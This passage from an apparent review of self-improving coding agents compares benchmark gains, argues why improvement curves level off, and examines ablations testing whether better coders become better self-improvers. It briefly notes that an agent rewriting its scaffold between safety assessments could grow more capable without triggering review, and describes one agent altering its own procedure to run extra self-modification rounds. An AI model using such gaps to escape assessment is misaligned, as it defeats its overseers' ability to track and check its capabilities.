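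| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 15 iterations | SWE-bench Verified, 50 | 17% | 53% | 36 | 43% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 800 evaluations | SWE-bench Verified, 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 16.7 | 28% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 8,000 evaluations | SWE-bench Verified, 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8.2 | 18% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 800 evaluations | Polyglot, about 60 | 20.3% | 30.5% | 10.2 | 13% |
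| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 200 evaluations | SWE-bench Verified, 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 | 32% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 200 evaluations | Polyglot, about 60 | 50.8% | 93.2% | 42.4 | 86% |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 generations | SWE-bench Pro, 60 | 60.0% | 85.6% | 25.6 | 64% |
| ELITE, established scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 generations | SWE-bench Pro, 60 | 71.7% | 83.3% | 11.7 | 41% |
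| Agentic Harness Engineering | Average of three models | 5 rounds | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 | 67.6% | 69.7% | 2.1 | 6% |

The three SWE-bench Verified rows don't establish a trend in self-improvement, since someone could use them to argue that it is speeding up or that it is running out. The final scores rose from 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine to 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, which looks like rapid progress. But the starting scores rose even faster, from 20.0% to 40.0% to 68.3%, so the gains shrank from 30.0 to 16.7 to 10.0 points.

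Neither conclusion follows, because the base model, starting scaffold, tasks and budget all differ from row to row. The first two runs used a model from 2024, while the Mendel Gödel Machine started with a 2026 model that already scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the Darwin Gödel Machine gained more points than ELITE, but ELITE removed a larger share of its failures.

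The same system's gains can vary widely with these conditions. On the same 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 16.7 points in its own study and 5.0 in the Mendel study, which used a different base model and a quarter as many evaluations. On Polyglot, it gained 10.2 points in its own study and 27.1 in the Mendel study. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30.0 points in its original run, 13.3 in the Huxley study, and 26.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the ELITE study.

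Surveys often list such figures side by side. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, has one table with the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Live-SWE-agent, which creates tools while it works on a task and went from 70.6% to 75.4%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) quotes several of the same headline scores, but notes where the task subsets and models differ. Only comparisons within a study are usable, because the systems share a starting agent, a base model and a budget.

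### How a weak starting scaffold enlarges the gain

Any gain can be split into two parts:

gain = (score of a good existing scaffold − starting score) + (final score − score of a good existing scaffold)

The first part of the gain comes from catching up with known designs, and the second from going beyond them. With OpenHands as the existing scaffold, the first part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain is 31 points and the second is −1, because the run ended one point below OpenHands. Starting with a cruder agent increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged, provided the run ends at the same level.

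An agent can be crude because of its settings as well as its code. SICA's first agent already had sub-agents and a second model that watched for loops and other problems, yet it scored only 17%. Robeyns and colleagues attribute this partly to their five-minute limit per task, which is short for software repairs. They say much of the early improvement came from making file editing faster and the agent cheaper to run, which would count for less under the usual conditions.

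In the two SWE-bench runs of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the run with the higher starting score also had the smaller gain. In the smaller run, the first agent had a file editor, a command line and one hour per task, and it scored 40.0%. In the larger run, Wang, Piękos and colleagues removed the file editor but allowed five hours per task, and the first agent scored 53.2% with the same base model. The tasks differed too, so the time limit may not account for the whole difference in starting scores.

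A low initial score predicts a large gain only if a weak scaffold is holding back a capable model. When Ren, Rong and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Qwen-3.7-Plus and kept the same starting scaffold, the initial score fell from 60.0% to 33.3%. Despite the extra room for improvement, ELITE gained 12.3 points instead of 25.6, and the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines also gained less.

Agents can make large early gains even when they start from an existing scaffold, if it still has obvious faults. In another case study from *RSIGym*, Claude Opus 5 improved an agent framework that sometimes stopped when its output was cut off or accepted unchecked claims that the work was finished. Most of the improvement came with the first rewrite, and later versions scored about the same.

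Ren, Rong and colleagues also tested ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established human-built scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model. The starting agent solved 43 of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The first accepted update added one task, the next two added four between them, and the last three added two, bringing the total to 50, well above the score of the carefully designed scaffold it started from. With fewer easy defects to fix, the agent made no large first gain, and its improvement was more even than in the run from the crude scaffold. The average gain per update rose from one task to two and then fell below one, so the gains did not keep growing.

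## Theoretical reasons why the curves level off

Nearly every curve so far slows down within a few dozen iterations, and two limits could explain this. The test sets one, because no agent can solve more than 100% of the tasks. The base model may set the other, because if its weights never change, some tasks may stay out of reach whatever scaffold surrounds it. The limit on the score has nothing to do with how well agents improve themselves. A limit set by the base model would matter much more to a forecaster, but nobody has measured one.

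### Why gains on a bounded score must shrink

Let s₀ be the starting score, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let gₜ be the amount by which iteration t raises the running best. The running best never falls, so no gₜ is negative. It also never exceeds 1, so after any number of iterations T

s₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T ≤ 1, and therefore g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T ≤ 1 − s₀

The gains can't add up to more than 1 − s₀, the distance from the starting score to a perfect score. So for any c > 0, at most (1 − s₀)/c iterations can gain c or more, and every gain after the last of them is smaller than c. Since this holds however small c is, the gains shrink toward zero. For example, an agent that starts at 20% can gain five percentage points or more at most 16 times, and one point or more at most 80 times.

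The proof requires no assumptions about the agent, so it applies equally to a team of programmers or a random search. It also doesn't establish when a curve will level off. The gains may grow for a while first, and a curve may stay flat for 50 iterations and then jump.

Faulty tests can lower the maximum score well below 100%, as they probably do on SWE-bench Verified. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) describe an extreme case in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. The program they wrote to score software repairs rejected 23 of 50 solutions known to be correct, so a perfect agent would have scored 54% before they fixed the program and replaced some of the tasks.

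### How a compounding agent can have a flat curve

The odds of solving a task have no upper limit, so they can serve as a rough measure of ability. The table follows two hypothetical agents that start with a 20% success rate. Agent A doubles its odds every ten iterations, which is exponential growth. Agent B doubles its odds in the first ten iterations, quadruples them in the next ten, then multiplies them by 8, 16 and 32 in the three sets of ten after that, so its growth rate keeps rising.

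| Iteration | A: odds | A: score | A: gain (points) | B: odds | B: score | B: gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20.0% | – | 0.25 | 20.0% | – |
| 10 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 13.3 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3 |
| 30 | 2 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 16 | 94.1% | 27.5 |
| 40 | 4 | 80.0% | 13.3 | 256 | 99.6% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 8 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 8,192 | 99.99% | 0.4 |

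In the last ten iterations B gains 0.4 points, even though its odds grow 32-fold. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that B had almost stopped improving. A flattening score is therefore compatible with compounding.

The usual remedy is to plot the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

The log-odds are zero at a score of 50% and have no limit in either direction. On this scale, A's curve is a straight line and B's bends upward. The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20% to 50%, which moved its log-odds from −1.39 to 0, a gain of 1.39. The Mendel Gödel Machine rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, according to its developers' summary, which moved its log-odds from 0.03 to 2.63, a gain of 2.60. The second gain is 1.4 times the first in percentage points but 1.9 times in log-odds. The two runs used different benchmarks and base models, so this comparison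 illustrates the effect of the scale and doesn't rank the systems.

On this scale, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain per iteration fell sixfold after agent 24, compared with fivefold when measured in percentage points, so the cap at 100% doesn't explain the slowdown.

Log-odds also have weaknesses. Near the top of the scale, a single task has a large effect. On a set of 60 tasks, going from 56 solved to 57 adds 0.31 to the log-odds, while going from 30 to 31 adds 0.07. The result also depends on the highest achievable score. The Mendel Gödel Machine's rise from 68.3% to 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified is a gain of 0.52 in log-odds if all tasks are solvable. If flawed tasks cap the score at 84%, and the formula uses 0.84 in place of 1, the same rise is a gain of 1.15.

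A benchmark's mix of tasks can also flatten the curve. If half the tasks are easy and the rest are far harder, even an agent whose ability compounds will score near 50% for a long time, and its log-odds will stay near zero. A benchmark has no natural unit of ability, so the shape of a curve always depends partly on the chosen scale.

For the same reason, a steepening curve doesn't prove compounding. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues built for the Mendel Gödel Machine, each task depends on five of an agent's 100 features being correct, so the expected score is about the share of correct features raised to the fifth power. Going from 70 correct features to 100 in steps of ten raises the score by 16 points, then 26, then 41. The gains grow even though the improver gets no better, because each correction helps more when more of the other features are already correct. The rise then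 stops abruptly because the model assumes one fixed, perfect scaffold.

### A ceiling set by the frozen model

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues extend the argument about bounded scores to systems with frozen weights. They consider a process that revises its work in rounds and replace the limit of 1 with any ceiling B on the quality it can reach. Their result has two halves:

- If quality can never exceed B, all the gains together amount to at most B minus the starting quality, so the gains shrink toward zero.
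- If every round gains at least some fixed amount c, quality eventually passes any B that anyone names, so there is no ceiling.

No percentage score can behave as the second half describes, however fast the agent improves. Sustained gains could appear only on an open-ended measure, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, where the proof of diminishing returns no longer applies. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect a plateau there, because agents overfit a fixed set of tests and the remaining errors get harder to fix, but they present this as a plausible argument, not a theorem.

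They then divide a self-improving system into frozen weights W and a scaffold C that it can rewrite, and make two assumptions:

1. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the system is able to make, without any change to the weights.
2. For given weights there is a best quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

The system therefore levels off at or below V*(W), and it can pass this ceiling only if its weights or architecture change. *SIA* (2026), for instance, describes a system that starts updating its weights once its scaffold has stopped improving.

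The first assumption is plausible. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent delayed by an unreliable test, one that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code. The agent writes a small script that isolates the problem, and keeps the script. In later rounds, it can check repairs it couldn't check before, even though its weights haven't changed.

A growing scaffold can therefore delay the leveling off. Suppose an agent starts at 20%, its current tools allow at most 50%, and each iteration closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The tenth iteration adds only 0.8 points, bringing the score to 46.8%, and the curve looks almost flat. If the agent then builds a tool that raises the limit to 65%, the next iteration adds 3.6 points. The curve flattens for good once new tools stop raising the limit. It can also level off while the limit is still rising, if the increases shrink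 quickly enough. Increases of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, never raise the limit by more than 20 points in total.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a system that rewrites its scaffold between assessments could become more capable without triggering a new one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights.

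The proof depends mostly on the second assumption. On a percentage score, this assumption is trivially true, since V*(W) can't exceed 100%. But a forecaster needs to know whether V*(W) is 55% or 95% for a given model, and the proof doesn't determine that. Computer-checked proofs confirm the algebra but not the two assumptions, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that no one has measured either of them.

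Zhou's experiments offer some indirect evidence for a ceiling below 100%. Rewriting the scaffold brought no gain in the hardest game environment, but either a lack of ability or a lack of useful feedback could explain this. Zhou had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning while it played, though not while it rewrote the scaffold. The ceiling he observed therefore applies to the weights when they play without reasoning, and the same weights might do better with it switched on.

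Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite work by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat human-designed improvement procedures when the model was strong but lost to them when the model was medium-strength. That would be expected if the model's ability limits how much a scaffold can help, though a weaker model may also be worse at finding good scaffolds.

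### Coding runs and development sessions

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for signs of leveling off in two datasets. In the first, a standard coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite. With two base models, three kinds of feedback and five repeats of each combination, this came to 1,650 runs. The agent revised its solutions but never its own scaffold, so these runs measure self-correction rather than self-modification.

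Most of the benefit came early. For Claude Sonnet, the average best score, measured as the share of tests passed, rose by 15.6 percentage points in the second round, 6.8 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. For the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains were 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points.

This is the shape the proof predicts, but two features of the experiment could produce it even without a ceiling. Issues the agent had already fixed stayed in the average as gains of zero. The program also stopped each run at the first complete success, so only the issues the agent had not yet fixed reached the later rounds. Counting only attempts with room for improvement removes the zeros but not the selection of harder issues. When the agent was told which tests still failed, 42% of Sonnet's remaining attempts improved in the second round, 36% in the third and 22% in the fourth, while the number of such attempts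 fell from 113 to 49.

The choice of base model mattered far more than the kind of feedback. Under SWE-bench's standard, which requires every test to pass, Sonnet fixed 71% to 75% of the issues and Haiku fixed 29% to 38%. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

The failures also overlapped. Counting each combination of model, feedback and repeat as a separate worker gives 30 workers. There was at least one issue that none of them solved, and at least half of them failed on 23 of the 55 issues, so a majority vote would have failed on those 23. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that, on a single task, picking the best of several agents' answers cannot beat the ceiling of the best agent. Across a benchmark, two agents that solve different tasks can together solve more than either does alone, provided the correct answers can be identified.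 An archive of varied agents could gain in this way, but it would gain less if the agents all share a base model and fail on the same tasks.

The second data set covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session is a series of commits (saved sets of changes) by the same developer and an AI tool, each less than four hours after the last. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, commits added and deleted fewer lines as the session went on. A typical commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before it.

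However, programmers did much the same before they had AI tools. In 9,395 older sessions from the same company, the figure was 86%, and the margins of error overlap. People usually make large changes first and polish afterward, whether or not there is a ceiling. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of quality, since a late one-line change may matter most. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had expected stronger models to keep a larger share of the code they wrote, but found no difference between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. They conclude that current practice levels off, but that they can't determine the cause from their data.

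### Whether Turing-complete code removes the ceiling

One objection to the idea of a ceiling is that these agents are written in Python, which is Turing-complete, meaning it can express every computation that any computer can carry out, given enough time and memory. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) argued in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* that a search over code can therefore, in theory, find any possible agent. Zhang and colleagues likewise write in *Hyperagents* that an agent able to edit all of its code "has the potential to build any computable machine."

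A theorem supports this view. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that a single transformer with finite numerical precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. An agent that combines such transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop can reproduce any computation. In this sense, a scaffold adds abilities that the model lacks.

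But the theorem shows only that a suitable agent exists for each computation, not that a particular pretrained model would find it. Finding it is the hard part, since there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible strings of just 100 printable characters, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run tried 80 modifications. The programs a run tests depend on what the base model tends to propose. If a model proposes a useful edit once in 100 attempts, there is a 45% chance that the edit never appears in 80 iterations. If it proposes the edit once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 99%.

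Giving an agent more freedom can make its search harder. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a Turing-complete framework in which an agent can rewrite any earlier step of its work. The number of possible states then grows so large that a good strategy is difficult to learn. The paper therefore goes on to study agents that can't rewrite past steps.

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks which problems an agent could ever become able to solve by revising itself. He groups problems by the outside information needed to solve them, such as a database or a teacher's answers. One class contains all the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve with the help of a resource A. Lu proves that an agent with access to A can solve only problems in this class, however often it rewrites itself and even if it rewrites the part that does the rewriting.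 This is because one fixed program with access to A could simulate the whole process step by step, treating each new version of the agent as data, and so solve anything the process can.

This limit is far too high to explain why the curves level off. The classes don't account for time, memory or cost. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a table, so it can quickly answer a growing range of questions without ever leaving its class. He states that his result doesn't limit practical improvement or its speed. The limit is even less relevant to a finite benchmark, since a short program with 500 stored solutions would score 100% on SWE-bench Verified.

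The same reasoning weakens the argument that these agents can keep improving because they write code in a Turing-complete language. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, which scored 20%, could already write and run any Python program, and so could its best descendant, which scored 50%. Since both agents had this ability, it can't explain the gain, and it gives no reason to expect another 30 points.

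### Where the ceiling lies and how fast a curve approaches it

Theory guarantees that a percentage score levels off, but it supplies neither the height of the plateau nor the time needed to reach it. Existing curves are too short to fill the gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine's running best was 20.0% at the start, 40.5% after 24 iterations and 50.0% after 80. Two quite different formulas pass through all three points, with t as the number of iterations:

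- approach to a ceiling: score = 50.8 − 30.8 × exp(−0.0456 × t)
- logarithmic growth: score = 20 + 8.31 × ln(1 + t / 2.23)

| Iterations | Approach to a ceiling | Logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 51% | 56% |
| 800 | 51% | 69% |

Under the first formula, the run had nearly reached its limit. Under the second, it would keep improving ever more slowly and reach 100% only after more than 30,000 iterations. Both formulas show diminishing returns, so growth was not accelerating on this scale under either one, but they give different predictions of how much a larger budget would improve the results.

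Replacing the base model can show whether it was the limiting factor. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose the opposite experiment, which keeps the model fixed and varies the scaffold. One agent would have no tools, the next could run tests, the next could also search the code, and the last could write new tools and keep them for later rounds. All would work on the same tasks for every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks each agent solves at least once in many attempts.

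If that share rises from one scaffold to the next, scaffolds can extend what a frozen model can do. If it also keeps rising during the tool-writing agent's run, so can self-modification. If it stays the same for all four, these scaffolds only help the model reach the same solutions sooner. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have specified this experiment but not run it.

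## Controlled tests of whether better coders improve themselves better

With a frozen base model, a run can compound only if better scaffolds produce better modifications as well as higher scores. Zhang and colleagues assumed they do when building the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent modifies itself by writing code. If this coupling assumption holds, each benchmark gain makes the next one easier to find; otherwise, the run is a long search in which the agents never get better at improving themselves.

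### The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption by rerunning the system with parts removed or held fixed. In the frozen-modifier version, the first agent writes every modification, however good later agents become. Another version has no archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent. A third keeps the archive but always branches from the highest scorer, much as SICA does.

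| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children still able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Frozen modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always branching from the best | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

With the frozen modifier, the score still rose 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. An improver that never changed therefore achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, which suggests that much of the gain comes from ordinary search.

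The archive made a bigger difference. Without it, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, even though its agents could still modify themselves. The losses from removing the archive (27 points) and freezing the modifier (11 points) add up to more than the whole 30-point gain, so each component contributes more when the other is present. For instance, a better modifier helps little if the search has to continue from a bad agent. The published comparisons don't include a version that lacks both, so they don't show how much the two depend on each other.

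*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) treats the same ablations as evidence that the recursive part matters. It argues that if a fixed meta agent could explain the full result, the frozen-modifier version should have been competitive, but that version finished 11 points behind. This is a fair argument that self-modification contributes something. But at most those 11 points are evidence for the coupling assumption, and better self-modification is only one possible explanation for them.

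### What freezing the modifier isolates

The published pseudocode for the two versions differs in one line. Let p be the parent and g₀ the first agent:

full system: child = p.modify(p)

frozen modifier: child = g₀.modify(p)

The first agent therefore still works on the best designs in the archive, but its own design doesn't change. Both conditions use the same base model, benchmark, rules for choosing parents and diagnosis step, in which o1 decides what to change. The comparison isolates how well an agent's scaffold lets it carry out a plan. For example, an evolved agent can replace a single passage in its own code, while the first agent's editing tool has to overwrite the whole file. The comparison doesn't test whether better coders choose better things to change.

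The evolving modifier produced fewer broken children. The shares in the table correspond to about 41 working children in 80 attempts for the full system and 26 for the frozen modifier. More working children give the search more chances to find a good agent, even if the typical working edit is no better. At its average rate, the full system would have produced its 26th working child shortly after the 50th attempt, before its best agent appeared. Its best score at that point was at least 40.5% but below 50.0%, compared with 39.0% for the frozen modifier after the same number of working children. At least some of the 11-point gap therefore came from having more children to choose from.

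Unequal spending could also explain the gap. The full run cost more than twice as much as the frozen-modifier run. Testing adds to the cost, because working children have to be tested, the strongest take the 200-task test, and evolved agents tend to use the base model more heavily on each task. An agent that has learned to retry or to compare several candidate patches may also spend more on each modification. With the same budget, the frozen modifier could have made many more attempts.

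Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that uses more resources but keeps improving is preferable to one that uses fewer but stagnates, and they report that the frozen modifier's gains tapered off quickly. Extra attempts might therefore not have helped it much. But they didn't extend that run, and the full system also slowed sharply after agent 24. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since the SWE-bench comparison used only one run of each version.

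Repeating the comparison many times, with the same starting point and equal budgets, would avoid these problems. The measure imp@k, the gain a fixed meta agent achieves by producing up to k new agents, comes close to this.

### Freezing an improver that makes its own diagnoses

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ran a similar comparison in *SelfSearch*, with an improver that also decides what to change. They adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent and developed two lines of descendants from it over ten generations. One line looked for missing capabilities, and the other for better ways to respond when an action fails. In each generation, both agents read records of the previous round of self-modification, including the reasoning, tool calls and errors, then revised their own code. No benchmark scores guided the search.

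In the frozen version, the first agent read the records and edited the latest code in each line, while its own code stayed the same. The table gives the average score of the two final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek-V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Full system | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Frozen improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| No records of earlier rounds | 74.2% | 83.8% |

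Freezing the improver lowered scores by 1.7 points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models, or about two to four tasks. The direction agrees with the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, but the effect is small, and in one of the two GPT lines the frozen improver did slightly better. Withholding the records lowered scores at least as much, so information about earlier attempts seems to have been as valuable as a better improver.

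The tools these agents built show that the two skills overlap only partly. On 269 benchmark tasks, the final GPT agents viewed selected lines of a file in 40% of cases and the DeepSeek agents in 34%. They had developed this ability while modifying themselves, and it carried over to ordinary coding. But the GPT agents never used another tool they had built, for reading the records of past modifications, on a benchmark task. An agent can therefore become better equipped to modify itself in ways that a coding score doesn't measure.

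### An agent's score and its descendants

Wang and colleagues approached the coupling assumption from another direction. If better coders are better improvers, an agent's score should predict how good its descendants become. To study this, they gave metaproductivity a formal definition based on an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants):

clade metaproductivity of a = expected true score of the agent selected from a's clade at the end of the run

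If selection is perfect, this is the expected score of the best agent in the clade. The expectation averages over all the ways the search might continue, so it depends on the search rules and remaining budget as well as on the agent.

Suppose that two agents, A and B, have the following families, and that every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 (45%) |
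| A1 | A | 8 (40%) |
| A2 | A | 10 (50%) |
| B | – | 7 (35%) |
| B1 | B | 9 (45%) |
| B2 | B | 10 (50%) |
| B3 | B1 | 12 (60%) |

A scores higher than B, but A's best descendant reaches only 50%, while B's reaches 60%. Pooled across each clade, the results are 27 of 60 tasks (45%) for A and 38 of 80 (47.5%) for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore favor B, while a rule based on the agents' own scores would favor A.

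To check how well such estimates work, Wang and colleagues examined the family trees from completed runs. They measured each agent's actual success by the highest score among its descendants. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the predictor was the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the pooled score of the clade, excluding the agent and the branch containing its best descendant, because that branch includes the score being predicted. In the example, this leaves A1 to predict A's success (40%) and B2 to predict B's (50%).

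The table shows the correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions that are based on more evaluations.

| Method and predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
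| Huxley-Gödel Machine, pooled clade | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score accounted for only 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score (the squared correlation). Wang and colleagues call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also warns that the best current agent may not be the most capable of producing stronger descendants.

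The mismatch counts against a tight coupling, but the correlations are hard to interpret. Some agents attempt only a few tasks, so their scores are noisy and would predict poorly even if true ability mattered a great deal. The pooled score is less noisy because it draws on more results. Agents with more descendants also have more chances of a high maximum, and each system gives more children to the agents it rates highly, which can make its own predictor look better than it is. The correlations also come from different family trees, so the three methods were not tested on the same agents.

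Metaproductivity also differs from skill at self-modification. A child inherits most of its parent's code, so their scores would be related even if an outside programmer wrote every edit. B's family may have done well because B was good at modifying code, or because its design was easy for anyone to improve. The figures therefore mainly show that a score is a poor guide to choosing parents. Even the practical benefit of choosing parents differently was modest, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine finished only about two tasks ahead of the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark.

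### What the theorem about metaproductivity assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that someone who knew the true clade metaproductivity of every agent could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. The theorem applies to a simplified setting with four main assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and nothing earns a reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test happens or what came before.
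- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

In this setting, the machine compares one parent with one child and keeps one of them. After that, it can reach only agents in the chosen agent's clade, so the expected final result of choosing an agent is exactly that agent's clade metaproductivity. The machine should therefore keep the agent with the higher clade metaproductivity, or the parent if the two are equal.

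The theorem gives a reason to estimate metaproductivity, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The pooled success rate averages past results, while clade metaproductivity concerns the agent that a future search will select. Wang and colleagues reduce this difference by testing strong agents more often, which gives those agents more weight in the average, but they don't prove a limit on the remaining error. The theorem also doesn't imply that metaproductivity rises during a run, as compounding would require.

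One agent in their experiments violated the assumption that each self-modification takes one fixed unit of work. It changed its own procedure so that a single instruction triggered several rounds of self-modification. This is a direct attempt to improve the process of improvement, and a benchmark of software repairs would measure its value only indirectly.

### How far coding skill carries over

The best argument that better coders are also better at improving themselves is that repairing software and modifying an agent are both repository edits. In each, the agent has to find the relevant code, change it and leave everything else working. A tool for replacing one passage is useful for both. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the two jobs even more alike, because o1 writes its plan for modifying the agent as a GitHub issue, like those in SWE-bench tasks.

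Self-improvement most closely resembles software repair here because o1 has already done the diagnosis. Without it, an agent trying to improve itself would have to work out why it failed, whereas a software repair starts with a report of what is wrong. Liu and colleagues obtained higher scores by letting the Mendel Gödel Machine compare several logs, which suggests that better diagnosis can help without a better coder.

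Judging a design also differs from fixing a bug, because hidden tests define a successful repair, while the value of a new workflow becomes clear only over many tasks. Ren and colleagues tried two ways for ELITE to choose one of seven children in each generation. When the base model chose by reading the code, the final agent scored 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro. When ELITE instead chose by scores on 30 of the benchmark's tasks, the final agent scored 91.7%. Each figure comes from a single run. The two final agents did about equally well on other benchmarks, so part of the difference probably comes from fitting to those 30 tasks.

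Side effects are harder to foresee when an agent edits its own code. One of Yang and colleagues' DeepSeek agents shortened long search results by keeping only the beginning and end of each line, which could hide the matching text in the middle. An agent in the other lineage noticed and repaired the fault in the next generation. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's automatic checks that each new version still ran properly, the gain disappeared, and the final score averaged 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's.

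In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call the link between task performance and self-modification ability a "limiting assumption" that is unlikely to hold outside coding. For example, an agent that learns to write better poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. They still hold that, for coding agents, a higher score directly reflects a greater capacity for self-modification, but the ablations don't fully support that claim.

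Freezing the modifier reduced the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain by 42% on Polyglot and 37% on SWE-bench. If the gains came from the resemblance between solving coding tasks and modifying an agent, the reduction should have been smaller on Polyglot. Most Polyglot exercises involve writing a solution from scratch in one file, which is less like modifying an agent, and a different base model solved them. Perhaps better editing tools help with every kind of coding, or perhaps the difference in spending matters more than the resemblance.

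### Whether stronger models write better updates

The coupling assumption also suggests that a model that solves more tasks should write better scaffold updates. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by using each of seven models as the improver for the same three task-solving agents. The table shows each improver's own score without updates and the average gain its updates gave those agents. It omits the seventh model, Qwen3.5-9B, because the study did not include that model's own score. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of tasks that require several software tools.

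| Improver | Own SWE-bench score | Gain from its updates (points) | Own MCP-Atlas score | Gain from its updates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 7.4 | 61.0% | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 7.4 | 54.0% | 2.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 8.0 | 42.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 5.9 | 28.0% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 8.2 | 25.0% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 7.8 | 3.6% | 2.3 |

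On SWE-bench, Qwen3-32B solved almost nothing, yet its updates helped slightly more than those of Claude Opus 4.6. Across three benchmarks, the best and worst improvers never differed by more than 3.1 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend on a stronger task solver and can spend less on the improver. On MCP-Atlas, however, better solvers mostly wrote better updates, with Qwen3-32B as the main exception.

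The relationship on SWE-bench may be weak because the improvers there could write only skills, which are reusable written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. On MCP-Atlas they could also change prompts and memories, but they could not rewrite the agent's program on either benchmark. A weak model may be able to write good advice. For one data-processing task, Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote guides with the same five steps, and either guide enabled the same agent to succeed. The study also compares different base models, while an archive-based run depends on whether better scaffolds around one model make it a better improver.

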